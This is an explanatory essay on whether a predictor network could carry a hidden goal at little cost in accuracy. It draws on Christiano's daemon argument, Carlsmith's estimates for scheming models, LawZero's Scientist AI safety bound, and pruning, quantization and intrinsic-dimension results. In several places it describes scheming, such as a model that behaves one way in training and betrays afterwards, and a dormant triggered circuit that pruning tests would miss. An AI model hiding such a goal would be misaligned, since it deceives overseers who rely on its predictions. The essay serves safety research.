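# Spare capacity in large neural networks and the cost of carrying extra functions

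## The question: would a hidden goal cost a predictor any accuracy?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. When the network receives an input, such as a piece of text, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. The parameters are fixed once training ends, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

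A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. The network usually represents it as a direction in the activations, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the stronger the sign of French. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one identifiable computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation that captures one aspect of its behaviour. It is unclear how neatly real networks divide into such parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits, and the ones that matched the ideal were synthetic, meaning that people had written them into a model by hand.

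To train a network, engineers choose a penalty, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower it. A predictor is a network whose penalty depends only on the accuracy of its probabilities. The usual example is a language model in its first stage of training. As it goes through a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average penalty over all tokens is called the loss, and it never reaches zero because no one's text is fully predictable.

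That recipe doesn't include any goals, but a model trained with it could still develop one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model with widely varied inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for each situation, and that this can happen in next-word prediction as well as in training for reward. A model that searches has its own objective, which only has to agree with the loss on the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that prediction is such a simple objective that predictors should present the easiest known version of this problem. If a predictor did have a hidden goal, meaning some computation that steers a few of its outputs towards an outcome instead of towards accuracy, would its predictions be any less accurate?

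### Room to spare, or every part in use

Engineers can delete many of a large network's weights with little effect on its performance, and a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Intuitively, a network with that much spare capacity should be able to carry one more function with almost no loss of accuracy.

The opposite intuition starts from training, which adjusts every weight for as long as some change would lower the loss. If all the weights are doing something useful, anything extra has to displace some of it. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a sharp form of this idea. He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for a reasoner with its own goals that predicts well only because good prediction happens to serve them. He suspected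 that it could not. If the daemon uses complicated reasoning to decide whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and predict just as accurately.

This shows at most that the goal requires some extra circuitry, not how much. It also concerns the smallest possible circuit, which training a neural network doesn't search for. Christiano noted that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity instead. In the discussion under the post, he granted that the argument plausibly covers only a system that reasons from a distant goal to the conclusion that it should predict well. It doesn't cover an aim that leads directly to good performance, as a taste for good food once led to having descendants, because there may be no extra reasoning to remove.

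### The parts of a hidden goal

A hidden goal would require several things in the weights. The network would need a way to distinguish the few inputs where steering would help the goal from the great majority where straight prediction would hide it better. It would also need a stored form of the goal and a search that compares possible outputs by what they would lead to. Finally, it would need a route from the search result to the output, strong enough to shift the final probabilities on the chosen inputs and inactive on the rest.

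A predictor of human behaviour may already contain much of the machinery a hidden goal needs. People plan and deceive, and a network that predicts their writing well probably has to represent both. One commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a circuit trained to predict an opponent's moves in a game, which already contains an adversarial agent in its model of the opponent. If the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, it can play as a different agent during training and turn on the predictor afterwards. Even the smallest accurate circuit would then contain the plan to betray. A network of this sort already needs search to make its predictions, so a hidden goal would perhaps add only the trigger, a pointer to one of the many aims the network can already represent, and the route to the output.

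In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave rough estimates for some of these parts, though for models that earn reward in training, not for pure predictors. He imagined a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If reasoning from "I want this later" to "so I should do well in training" takes ten steps, and the network does no useful work during them, the reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available compute. He estimated that representing a concept such as honesty, so that a goal can refer to it, takes no more than a millionth of the parameters, which is a million parameters in a model with a trillion. Checking whether the time to act has come would take additional computation, and he thought it could be hard work for a closely monitored model.

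Carlsmith called the calculation hazy, and it is. A model that stores the conclusion, or reasons in parallel with its other work, might need far fewer extra resources. He also thought that differences of this size could easily be negligible compared with other factors, such as how early the engineers stop training. The figures also count compute and parameters rather than predictive accuracy, and diverting a thousandth of the compute could reduce accuracy noticeably or hardly at all.

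### What counts as a cost

The relevant measure is excess loss, or how much higher the network's loss is than it would have been without the extra function, at the same size and after the same training. Size and training must both be held fixed because a slightly larger network or more training could offset the increase in loss, and the function would then appear to have no effect.

Carrying an extra function can cause excess loss in three ways. The function takes up storage, because its parameters could have held facts or patterns useful for prediction. It can cause interference, when its features and circuits overlap with those used for prediction and introduce errors into them. It can also displace learning, because training has a limited number of updates, and the network learns nothing about its data from those that build the function or repair what it disturbed.

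An extra function can take up storage, interfere with the network's other functions, or displace learning during training, and these effects can occur separately. A function stored in weights the network wasn't using takes up no needed storage, but it may still interfere. An experiment that inserts a function into a finished network cannot measure displaced learning, however carefully it measures the other effects, because the original training is already over.

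A hidden goal also raises the loss on average when it acts, by moving probabilities away from the best available estimates. The size of the increase depends mostly on how often the goal acts. If a function worsens the prediction of one token in a million, adding 5 nats of loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.000005 nats per token, which nobody would notice. A dormant function, one that affects outputs only on rare inputs, may never act on the training data. In that case, it can raise the training loss only by taking up capacity.

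### The Scientist AI argument

Much of the interest in this question comes from a proposal for safe AI by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" around a predictor with no goals. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. Most human writing enters its training data as a record that somebody wrote something, so that the network learns to explain people's claims instead of imitating them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition called consequence-invariance. LawZero does not intend to start from an existing language model, but the predictor could use the same kind of network, with the same spare capacity or lack of it.

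Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad range of causal models of the world and reweighting them by how well they explain the dataset. They require the training objective *J* to be zero for the posterior *P*ₙ and positive for any other predictor *Q*. At the exact minimum, the predictor therefore gives the same answers as the posterior, and a hidden goal cannot change any of them.

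Real training stops above the minimum because computing the exact posterior is generally infeasible. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort predictors into thin loss bands, within which *J* is about the same, and ask what share of each band is dangerous. Their definition of danger involves a guardrail that withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own forecasts, would raise the odds of a designated harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the odds of that harm beyond a limit the designers have set. That typically requires the predictor to underestimate the harm repeatedly and consistently on the right questions.

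The central theorem bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor, at any step:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band when predictors are drawn at random, as they are when the network is initialised. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. The proof is short. After training, the share in each band is at most the product of these two numbers, so the average over bands is too. The only hard part is showing that the product is small.

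For *R*_shell, the argument is combinatorial. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used Go as an example. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes about a hundred such moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper's example is a chatbot that could harm its users' mental health, with 100 users and 100 safety-critical turns for each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error in the dangerous direction, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors in that direction is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

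For *C*_bad, the argument is that training has no signal pointing towards harm, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. This half seems shakier to me. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises people who infer from a count of possible networks that scheming is likely. It points out that far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than fit it and generalise, so a count would lead us to expect overfitting, yet training often finds networks that generalise. The example is an equally good objection to a count that makes danger look unlikely, because it shows that training can pick out a rare kind of network from many with equal training loss, even though the loss does not favour that kind.

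### Where the rarity could fail

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues break the dangerous share of a band into four terms:

dangerous share ≤ exp(*K* + *K*^μ + log *N* − *d*Ψ)

The first three terms make danger more common. *K* measures how much the quantities that drive training, such as gradients, incidentally reveal about which predictors are dangerous. *K*^μ measures how much random initialisation already favours dangerous predictors, and *N* is the number of distinct patterns of error that would produce the harm. The last term, *d*Ψ, makes danger rarer. Here *d* is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ is the rate per dimension at which danger becomes rarer. Since *d* is enormous, the last term should easily outweigh the other three, provided that Ψ is not tiny.

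In the simplest case, the predictors in a band are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. If the harm involves *m* of the *d* directions, a typical predictor has only a fraction *m*/*d* of its total deviation in those directions. If *m* is ten thousand and *d* is a trillion, that fraction is one in a hundred million, and a predictor with enough of its error in those directions to cause the harm would be extremely rare.

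Loss landscapes are not uniform spheres, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity exponent "can collapse if harm-relevant deviations align with high-volume flat directions". A flat direction is a way of changing the predictor that barely changes the loss. A band extends far along such a direction, so it contains many predictors with large deviations there, and deviations that seemed rare become common. The function that spoils one token in a million shows how this could happen under next-token loss, since doubling the damage it does each time raises the loss by only another 0.000005 nats.

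Their design partly addresses this by requiring training to give safety-relevant questions at least a fixed share of the weight in *J*, so that errors on them show up in the loss. That should help with the dangers that the designers can turn into training questions. But the share is spread across an enormous number of questions, and a deviation confined to a few of them could still add little to the loss.

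The argument also counts behaviours and does not measure capacity. It treats a predictor as a table of answers, and *d* depends on the number of queries, not the number of weights. Two networks that give the same answer to every query in the table are the same predictor, even if one contains extra machinery. The bound therefore has no term for the storage a hidden goal takes up or the interference it causes.

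Real networks compute all their answers with shared weights, which also affects the counting. If one feature feeds every estimate of harm, a small change to that feature could lower thousands of estimates together. Ten thousand coordinated errors might then need little more machinery than one, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would be far too small.

Bengio and colleagues hold that coordinated deception raises a predictor's loss because it produces wrong answers. Carrying the machinery for a hidden goal could raise the loss separately, and the size of that increase could strengthen or weaken their argument. If it is large, predictors with hidden goals fall in high-loss bands, which training leaves as the loss falls. If it is close to zero, such predictors can occur in nearly every band, including those where a well-trained network ends up, and safety depends on *R*_shell and *C*_bad alone. Neither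 number can be computed directly in practice. The paper proposes searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, which could show that *R*_shell is not small but could not prove that it is.

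## What can be removed from a trained network

If a large network has room for a hidden goal, engineers should be able to delete part of the network without making its predictions much worse. They often do this, a practice called pruning, to make models cheaper to run. Their results are the most direct measurements of redundancy, the share of a network's weights they can remove or store less precisely with little change in performance.

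### How pruning works

Pruning begins with a score for every weight. The simplest score is the weight's size, because a weight near zero has little effect on whatever passes through it. But a small weight on a busy input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is almost always near zero. Wanda, a pruning method for language models from 2023, therefore multiplies size by activity. An engineer runs a sample of text through the network, known as calibration text, and scores the weight from input *j* to neuron *i* as

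score = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖

Here |*W*ᵢⱼ| is the size of the weight and ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the strength of the input on the sample (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 20 scores 2, so the method would remove the larger weight first. It sets the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron to zero. This is a form of one-shot pruning, since it takes one pass and no further training.

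Setting scattered weights to zero rarely makes a model faster. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *From LLMs to LRMs* that graphics processors typically run faster only when more than 90% of the weights are zero, but a language model's performance usually collapses above 50%. Structured pruning instead removes whole neurons, layers, or attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones).

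The last step is to repair the network with a little more training. Removing a part changes the inputs to everything after it, and the training lets the remaining weights adjust. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, applied the whole sequence to Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or code. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on ordinary questions and dialogue, removed the lowest-scoring neurons, and then trained an adapter, a small change added to the frozen weights.

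The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 94.5% of a set of school word problems when intact, 85.7% after losing a fifth of its neurons, and 57.9% after losing 35%. Repair raised the last figure to 73.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 84.0% to 22.4% after losing 35% of its neurons and recovered to 51.3% after repair. When Siam and colleagues reversed the order of removal and took out the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task, performance collapsed completely. Any estimate of redundancy therefore depends on which parts are removed and which task is tested.

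### Lottery tickets

Weights that can be removed after training may still have been needed during it. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested this in 2018 by training a network, removing the smallest weights, resetting the rest to their original random values, and training only those. In small image classifiers, they found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20% of the original weights that learned the task as well as the full network. They called these subnetworks winning tickets. The same subnetworks did worse when they started from new random values, so the particular starting weights mattered. The lottery-ticket hypothesis is that large networks generally contain such subnetworks.

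The original procedure was less successful on larger networks. In 2019 Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues found that they had to reset the weights of deeper image classifiers to their values from early in training, rather than to their initial values. Other researchers have found subnetworks that need no training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes one, found inside an untrained Wide-ResNet50 image classifier, that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet34 on a standard set of photographs.

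*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model contains many sparse subnetworks that each suffice for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that randomly selecting enough parameters reliably yields one. According to *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025), theorists have proved variants of the lottery ticket hypothesis but not the original, which requires the small network to learn as well as the large one.

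Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied what a winning ticket preserves. In their toy networks, the ticket's starting weights already placed features close to where they would end up, in positions where they interfered little with one another. A larger network has more starting positions, so its extra weights may help training find a solution even if the finished network can work without them. An extra function that occupied those weights from the start could then slow the learning of everything else, and pruning the finished network would not reveal that slowdown.

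### How much language models can lose

In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and neurons from Qwen3 models of four sizes. They froze the weights, attached an adjustable multiplier, or gate, to each head and neuron, and trained the gates on 30 million tokens of text. A penalty pushed a chosen share of the gates to zero. The remaining gates could grow or shrink, so the method also partly compensates for what it removes.

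The table shows average accuracy on nine question-answering benchmarks, accuracy on MathQA (one of the nine), and the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. For the last column, I converted the published perplexities into losses in nats (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss).

| Qwen3 model | Average, intact | Average, 20% removed | Average, 50% removed | MathQA, intact | MathQA, 50% removed | Rise in loss, 50% removed |
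|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 46.5% | 23.3% | 0.39 nats |
| 8B | 68.0% | 65.9% | 51.8% | 49.5% | 24.3% | 0.58 nats |
| 14B | 71.6% | 70.7% | 58.5% | 56.9% | 28.4% | 0.50 nats |
| 32B | 72.1% | 71.1% | 66.5% | 58.3% | 37.8% | 0.25 nats |

Larger models kept more of their accuracy. Random guessing would score about 36% on average across these benchmarks. After losing half their heads and neurons, the 32B model kept roughly 85% of its lead over guessing, and the 4B model kept about 40% of its lead. The increase in loss tracked model size less consistently, since the 4B model's loss rose less than that of the 8B or 14B model. However, the 4B model started from a much higher loss and may have had less capability to lose.

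With 20% removed, the 32B model's loss fell by 0.05 nats. Training the gates probably tuned the model towards ordinary prose, which lowered the loss by more than the deletions raised it. The removed parts are unlikely to have been harmful. The original model had no gate training, so the fall is not a fair measure of excess loss.

Without repair, language models are much more fragile. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed 7 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and changed nothing else. With their own method of choosing layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 to 22.2, an increase of 0.83 nats. With three earlier methods, it rose above 200, an increase of more than 3 nats. They look for layers that receive similar activations, but point out that two such layers may not perform the same function.

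Pruning harms long reasoning most. Ding and colleagues compared two models built on Llama-3.1-8B, one tuned to answer directly and the other to write out long chains of reasoning first. They calibrated and repaired each pruned model using data it had already been trained on. When they permanently removed a fifth of the parameters, the direct model lost on average 10 to 13% of its score on multiple-choice tasks, while the reasoning model lost 44 to 50% of its score on mathematics, code and science. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the reasoning model solved 20% of the problems before pruning and at most one problem afterwards.

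The comparison changes both the model and the tasks, so it does not show which of them makes pruning more harmful. Answer length alone could explain much of the difference. If pruning adds an average of one answer-ruining mistake per thousand tokens, a ten-token answer still has a 99% chance of avoiding one, but a thousand-token answer has only a 37% chance. A predictor's loss would barely change, because it is averaged over single tokens.

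### Storing the weights less precisely

Engineers can also keep every weight but round its value, which is called quantization. A weight stored in 16 bits can take about 65,000 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take 16 and one stored in 2 bits only 4. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 800 evaluations of rounded models, measuring how much of their lead over random guessing the models kept.

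Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B lost nothing measurable when rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, the smallest kept 71% of its lead and the largest kept 98%. At 3 bits, the smallest kept 31% and the largest 88%, and at 2 bits no model kept more than 9%. Size therefore helps at 4 and 3 bits but not at 2. The rounding method also matters a great deal. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 38% of its lead with simple rounding and 91% with the best of the four methods.

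Networks learn part of this tolerance during training. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) found that rounding errors built up quickly from layer to layer in randomly initialised networks and much more slowly in trained ones, even though nobody had trained them to withstand rounding. The final step from activations to token scores also tends to preserve the scores of the most likely tokens. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models introduce smaller errors at each layer and amplify them less afterwards.

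Longer training might use up a network's spare capacity. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both concluded that rounding a model's weights does more damage when the model was trained on more tokens relative to its size. If they were right, the small models that companies now train for a very long time would have little redundancy left.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, offer a different explanation. They rounded the weights of hundreds of intermediate versions of openly published models, which had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding rose early in training and then stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens. It rose sharply only when, near the end of training, the developers reduced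 the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

They then trained their own 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had come down, all the models were damaged to a similar degree, despite a tenfold difference in tokens per parameter. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a different learning-rate schedule, damage grew more slowly with training length in the 70-million-parameter model and did not grow at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

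This probably happens because small adjustments let the weights settle into a narrower valley of the loss, where a slight displacement raises the loss more. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured a sharp rise in curvature at the same point in training. They also found that models with about the same loss could tolerate rounding differently, depending on the learning rate, so tolerance is a poor measure of how much a network has stored. But they tested only rounding. Deleting a weight usually disturbs the network more, and longer training could still make pruning more harmful.

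### Repair after damage

A part can also look removable because other parts take over its function as soon as it is gone. Language models do this without further training, an effect known as self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, using six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The sizes ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

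Gupta and colleagues used test sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Retrieval heads find the right name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads then lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict.

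When the researchers disabled some retrieval heads, they split the effect into five quantities:

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*D* is the deficit, the contribution to the margin that the disabled heads no longer make. *R* is the release, the amount by which the suppression heads subtract less now that there is less to suppress. *B* is the backup, the net change in what all the other heads and neurons contribute. *N* accounts for a change in how the last layer rescales its activations. *H* is the harm, the part of the deficit that reaches the output. The equation balances by definition, so it is useful for showing where the repair comes from.

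At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model repaired about 0.55, leaving the margin slightly larger than before the damage. The 12B model repaired only about 0.12, so 0.38 remained as harm. A second experiment used fresh sentences and a deficit of about 0.8 logits, with these results:

| Pythia model | *D* | *R* | *B* | *N* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
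| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Most of the difference comes from how much suppression there is to release. The intact 410M model suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits, and the 12B model by only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot partway through their layers and correct for it later, while large models reach the answer more directly. The change across the six sizes looks abrupt rather than gradual. In the second experiment, none of the three smaller models lost any margin, while each of the three larger ones lost more than half of the deficit.

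The large models still respond to damage. Preventing the most helpful backup heads in the 12B model from adjusting increased the harm by another 0.30 logits. Other components probably changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit, although the study did not test this. Rounding the retrieval heads to 4 bits instead of disabling them gave a similar overall pattern. In the 410M model, 55% of the deficit reached the output, compared with 91% in the 12B model.

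This can be consistent with the results on Qwen3, where larger models coped better with pruning, because the two experiments controlled for different things. Huang and colleagues removed an equal share of each model, choosing the parts whose loss would do the least harm. Gupta and colleagues caused equal damage to one important circuit. The harm from any deletion is the damage it does minus the amount repaired. A large model has more parts of little importance, so removing the same share may do much less initial damage, even if the model then repairs a smaller fraction of it. For example, a small model that suffers 2 units of damage and repairs 80% ends up with 0.4 units of harm, while a large model that suffers 0.4 units and repairs 25% ends up with 0.3.

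In the Qwen3 experiment, some of the repair also came from the gates, which are outside the original network, and the scores were averages over nine benchmarks. When Gupta and colleagues removed half of the attention heads at random, they found no clear trend in repair with model size. Repair declined with size only when the removed heads included many of the top retrieval heads. A large model can therefore hold up well on average while a particular skill remains easy to damage.

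I would not generalise far from one sentence template. The retrieval study found a similar pattern in OPT, another older family of models, but the Pythia models differ in more than size. They were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the 410M model had about 29 times as many tokens per parameter as the 12B model, which could affect how it learned to correct itself. If the result holds more widely, an extra function that disturbed an important circuit would raise the loss more in a large network than in a small one, but the large network would also have more room for the function where it disturbed nothing important.

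### The skills that go first

Average scores can hide the loss of a skill that the tests rarely use. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and then asked it questions in nine languages. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

Compression also affects other skills unevenly. Removing half the heads and neurons from the 32B Qwen3 model lowered its average score by 5.6 points and its MathQA score by 20.6. When Zhou and colleagues rounded Qwen3-8B to 3 bits, it kept 90% of its lead over guessing on common-sense questions and about 77% on questions that needed knowledge or reasoning.

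A pruned network often still contains answers it can no longer produce. Wen and colleagues tested a pruned model on questions that the intact model could answer both freely and as multiple choice. For 39% of these questions in Swahili, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from a list. In such cases, across all the languages, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from the model's top choice to its third or fourth. Showing the model one worked example cut the gap between the pruned and intact models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

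Overall, the pruned model gave the right answer 37.8% of the time when it always chose its most likely token, down from 46.9% before pruning. When the researchers instead sampled ten answers and counted a success if any was right, the rate fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%, so pruning had mostly made the right answers less likely without removing them. Accuracy in Bengali and Telugu recovered much less with sampling, so the model may have lost some of its knowledge in those languages.

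Recall of memorised text is even rarer in normal use. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained on/off gates for the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the gates to remove as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text. The gates removed 729 heads, and perplexity on separate Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2.

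By that measure, 61% of the heads were redundant. Removing 729 heads at random raised perplexity to 147, so the gates had correctly identified heads that ordinary prediction could do without. But the gates were not a test of whether those heads had other functions. The intact model could continue 5,590 known passages from its training data word for word when given the first 16 tokens of each, and the pruned model could continue only 315.

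### Removable and vacant weights

A weight is vacant if it does nothing, so the network could use it for a new function without losing anything. Pruning finds weights that can be removed, but these may not be vacant. A removable weight might instead duplicate other weights, protect against noise, or belong to something the network rarely uses. The loss from replacing it with an extra function would be different in each case.

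Duplicates make redundancy look larger than it is when researchers test parts one at a time. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, the network loses the skill only when both are removed. The network could still use one of them for an extra function instead, without any immediate loss. It would then have no backup, but training on prediction rewards a backup only if it improves some prediction.

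Copies that reduce noise are different because each one contributes a little. Suppose that four parts of a network estimate the same quantity with independent errors. Their average has half the typical error of a single estimate. Removing two of the parts raises the average's typical error by about 40%, which may not change any answers on a benchmark but will usually make the network's probabilities slightly worse. Interference between overlapping features is one source of such noise. If another function took over the capacity used by the extra copies, the network's loss would rise.

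Removing a rarely used fact from a network barely changes its average loss, just as a goal that rarely affects the output barely raises it. A network can lose many such facts before the average loss changes noticeably. But training stored those facts because they lowered the loss, so the weights that held them were not spare capacity.

The pruning results suggest a rough upper limit on how much the loss rises when an extra function takes up space in a network. Removing half the heads and neurons of the 32B Qwen3 model raised the loss by 0.25 nats, an average of 0.0005 nats for each thousandth of the model's heads and neurons. The first thousandth should raise it by less, since the method removes the least useful parts first. This estimate is rough because training the gates lowered the loss at the same time, so the deletions alone may have raised it somewhat more. The estimate also leaves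 out interference and displaced learning.

These tests would count a dormant function as redundant, and therefore as spare capacity, even though the function already occupies that capacity. Suppose a circuit becomes active only after a particular phrase, and the calibration text never contains that phrase. The inputs to the circuit's later weights stay near zero throughout the sample, so Wanda gives those weights low scores however large they are. Training gates on the same text would not favor keeping them either.

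Pruning might sometimes remove such a function for the same reason it removed most of the recitation from GPT-2 XL. But a hidden goal that relies on the network's ordinary knowledge and planning would share many weights with useful predictions, and pruning would keep those weights. The Swahili answers show that a skill can survive in a weakened form and return with a small hint, so a dormant function that is inactive after pruning might still be there.

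## How few adjustable numbers a new behaviour needs

Pruning tests how much of a network can be removed. Engineers can also keep every weight and measure how few adjustable numbers the network needs to learn a new behaviour. A few hundred are sometimes enough in a network with hundreds of millions of weights, so it may seem that a large network could take on a hidden goal using almost none of its capacity.

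### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the measurement. Ordinary training can adjust all *D* weights of a network independently. They froze the starting weights, picked *d* random directions in the space of all possible weights, and let training move only along those:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *Pz*

Here *θ*₀ is the list of *D* starting weights, *P* is a fixed random table with *D* rows and *d* columns, and *z* is the list of *d* numbers that training adjusts. Each number in *z* shifts all the weights at once, in proportions set by *P*. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger *d*, and the intrinsic dimension is the first value of *d* at which the network reaches 90% of the score it gets when training can adjust every weight.

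The toy example has 1,000 adjustable values. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent ways to change the values without breaking any condition. Ten random directions are enough to reach a solution, but nine are almost never enough. In general, if the solutions form a flat set with *s* dimensions, then *D* = *d* + *s*, where *D* is the number of adjustable values and *d* is the number of random directions needed.

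A small classifier of handwritten digits, with 199,210 weights, needed only about 750 adjustable numbers, a count called its intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues then built 20 versions of different widths and depths. The number of weights varied 24-fold but the intrinsic dimension only 1.33-fold, so nearly every extra weight was redundant. Harder tasks needed more adjustable numbers. Two networks that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes needed 2,900 and 9,000, and a classifier for the much larger ImageNet collection needed over 500,000, at least 40% of its weights.

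The digit classifier seems to have 99.6% of its dimensions free for other uses, but this depends heavily on the 90% standard. When Li and colleagues required the full score, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and could come close to *D*. An extra function that reduced a predictor's accuracy by a tenth would be very damaging, so we can learn little from these figures about small amounts of excess loss.

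*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest *d* at which a random *d*-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For a flat set, this agrees with the formula above. But for any set of solutions that fits inside a finite region, the definition gives the full number of weights, because a smaller plane always has some chance of missing the region. The paper therefore suggests relaxed versions that accept near-solutions or a small chance of a miss. Any practical figure depends on that tolerance and on whether training finds a solution that the plane contains.

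### Starting from a pretrained model

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the method to language models already trained on a large body of text, so the frozen starting weights were the trained model's rather than random. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 adjustable numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. It needed 774 to judge whether two questions meant the same thing.

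The 90% standard is again lenient. About two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers yes scores about 67%. If full training reaches 90%, the standard is 81%, and training the 207 numbers has to achieve only about 60% of full training's improvement over always answering yes.

The trends are more informative than the figures. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, although the model never saw data from those tasks. Harder tasks generally needed more adjustable numbers. Larger models needed fewer, but that comparison is less controlled because it used published models that differed in training as well as size.

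Size made almost no difference in the digit classifiers, which started from random weights. The contrast suggests that pretraining gives a large model more ready-made parts that a small change can use.

### Low-rank adapters

Random directions through a whole network are awkward to work with. For RoBERTa-Large, a full table *P* with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes. Engineers more often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which dates from 2021. Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. LoRA freezes a matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin ones:

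*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. At rank one, *A* is a single column and *B* a single row, so the adapter has 8,000 numbers. *B* picks out one direction in the incoming activations, and *A* sets one direction in the outgoing activations. The further the input lies along the first direction, the more the adapter adds along the second. Each additional rank adds another pair of directions. After training, engineers can add *AB* to *W*, so the adapted network has as many weights as the original.

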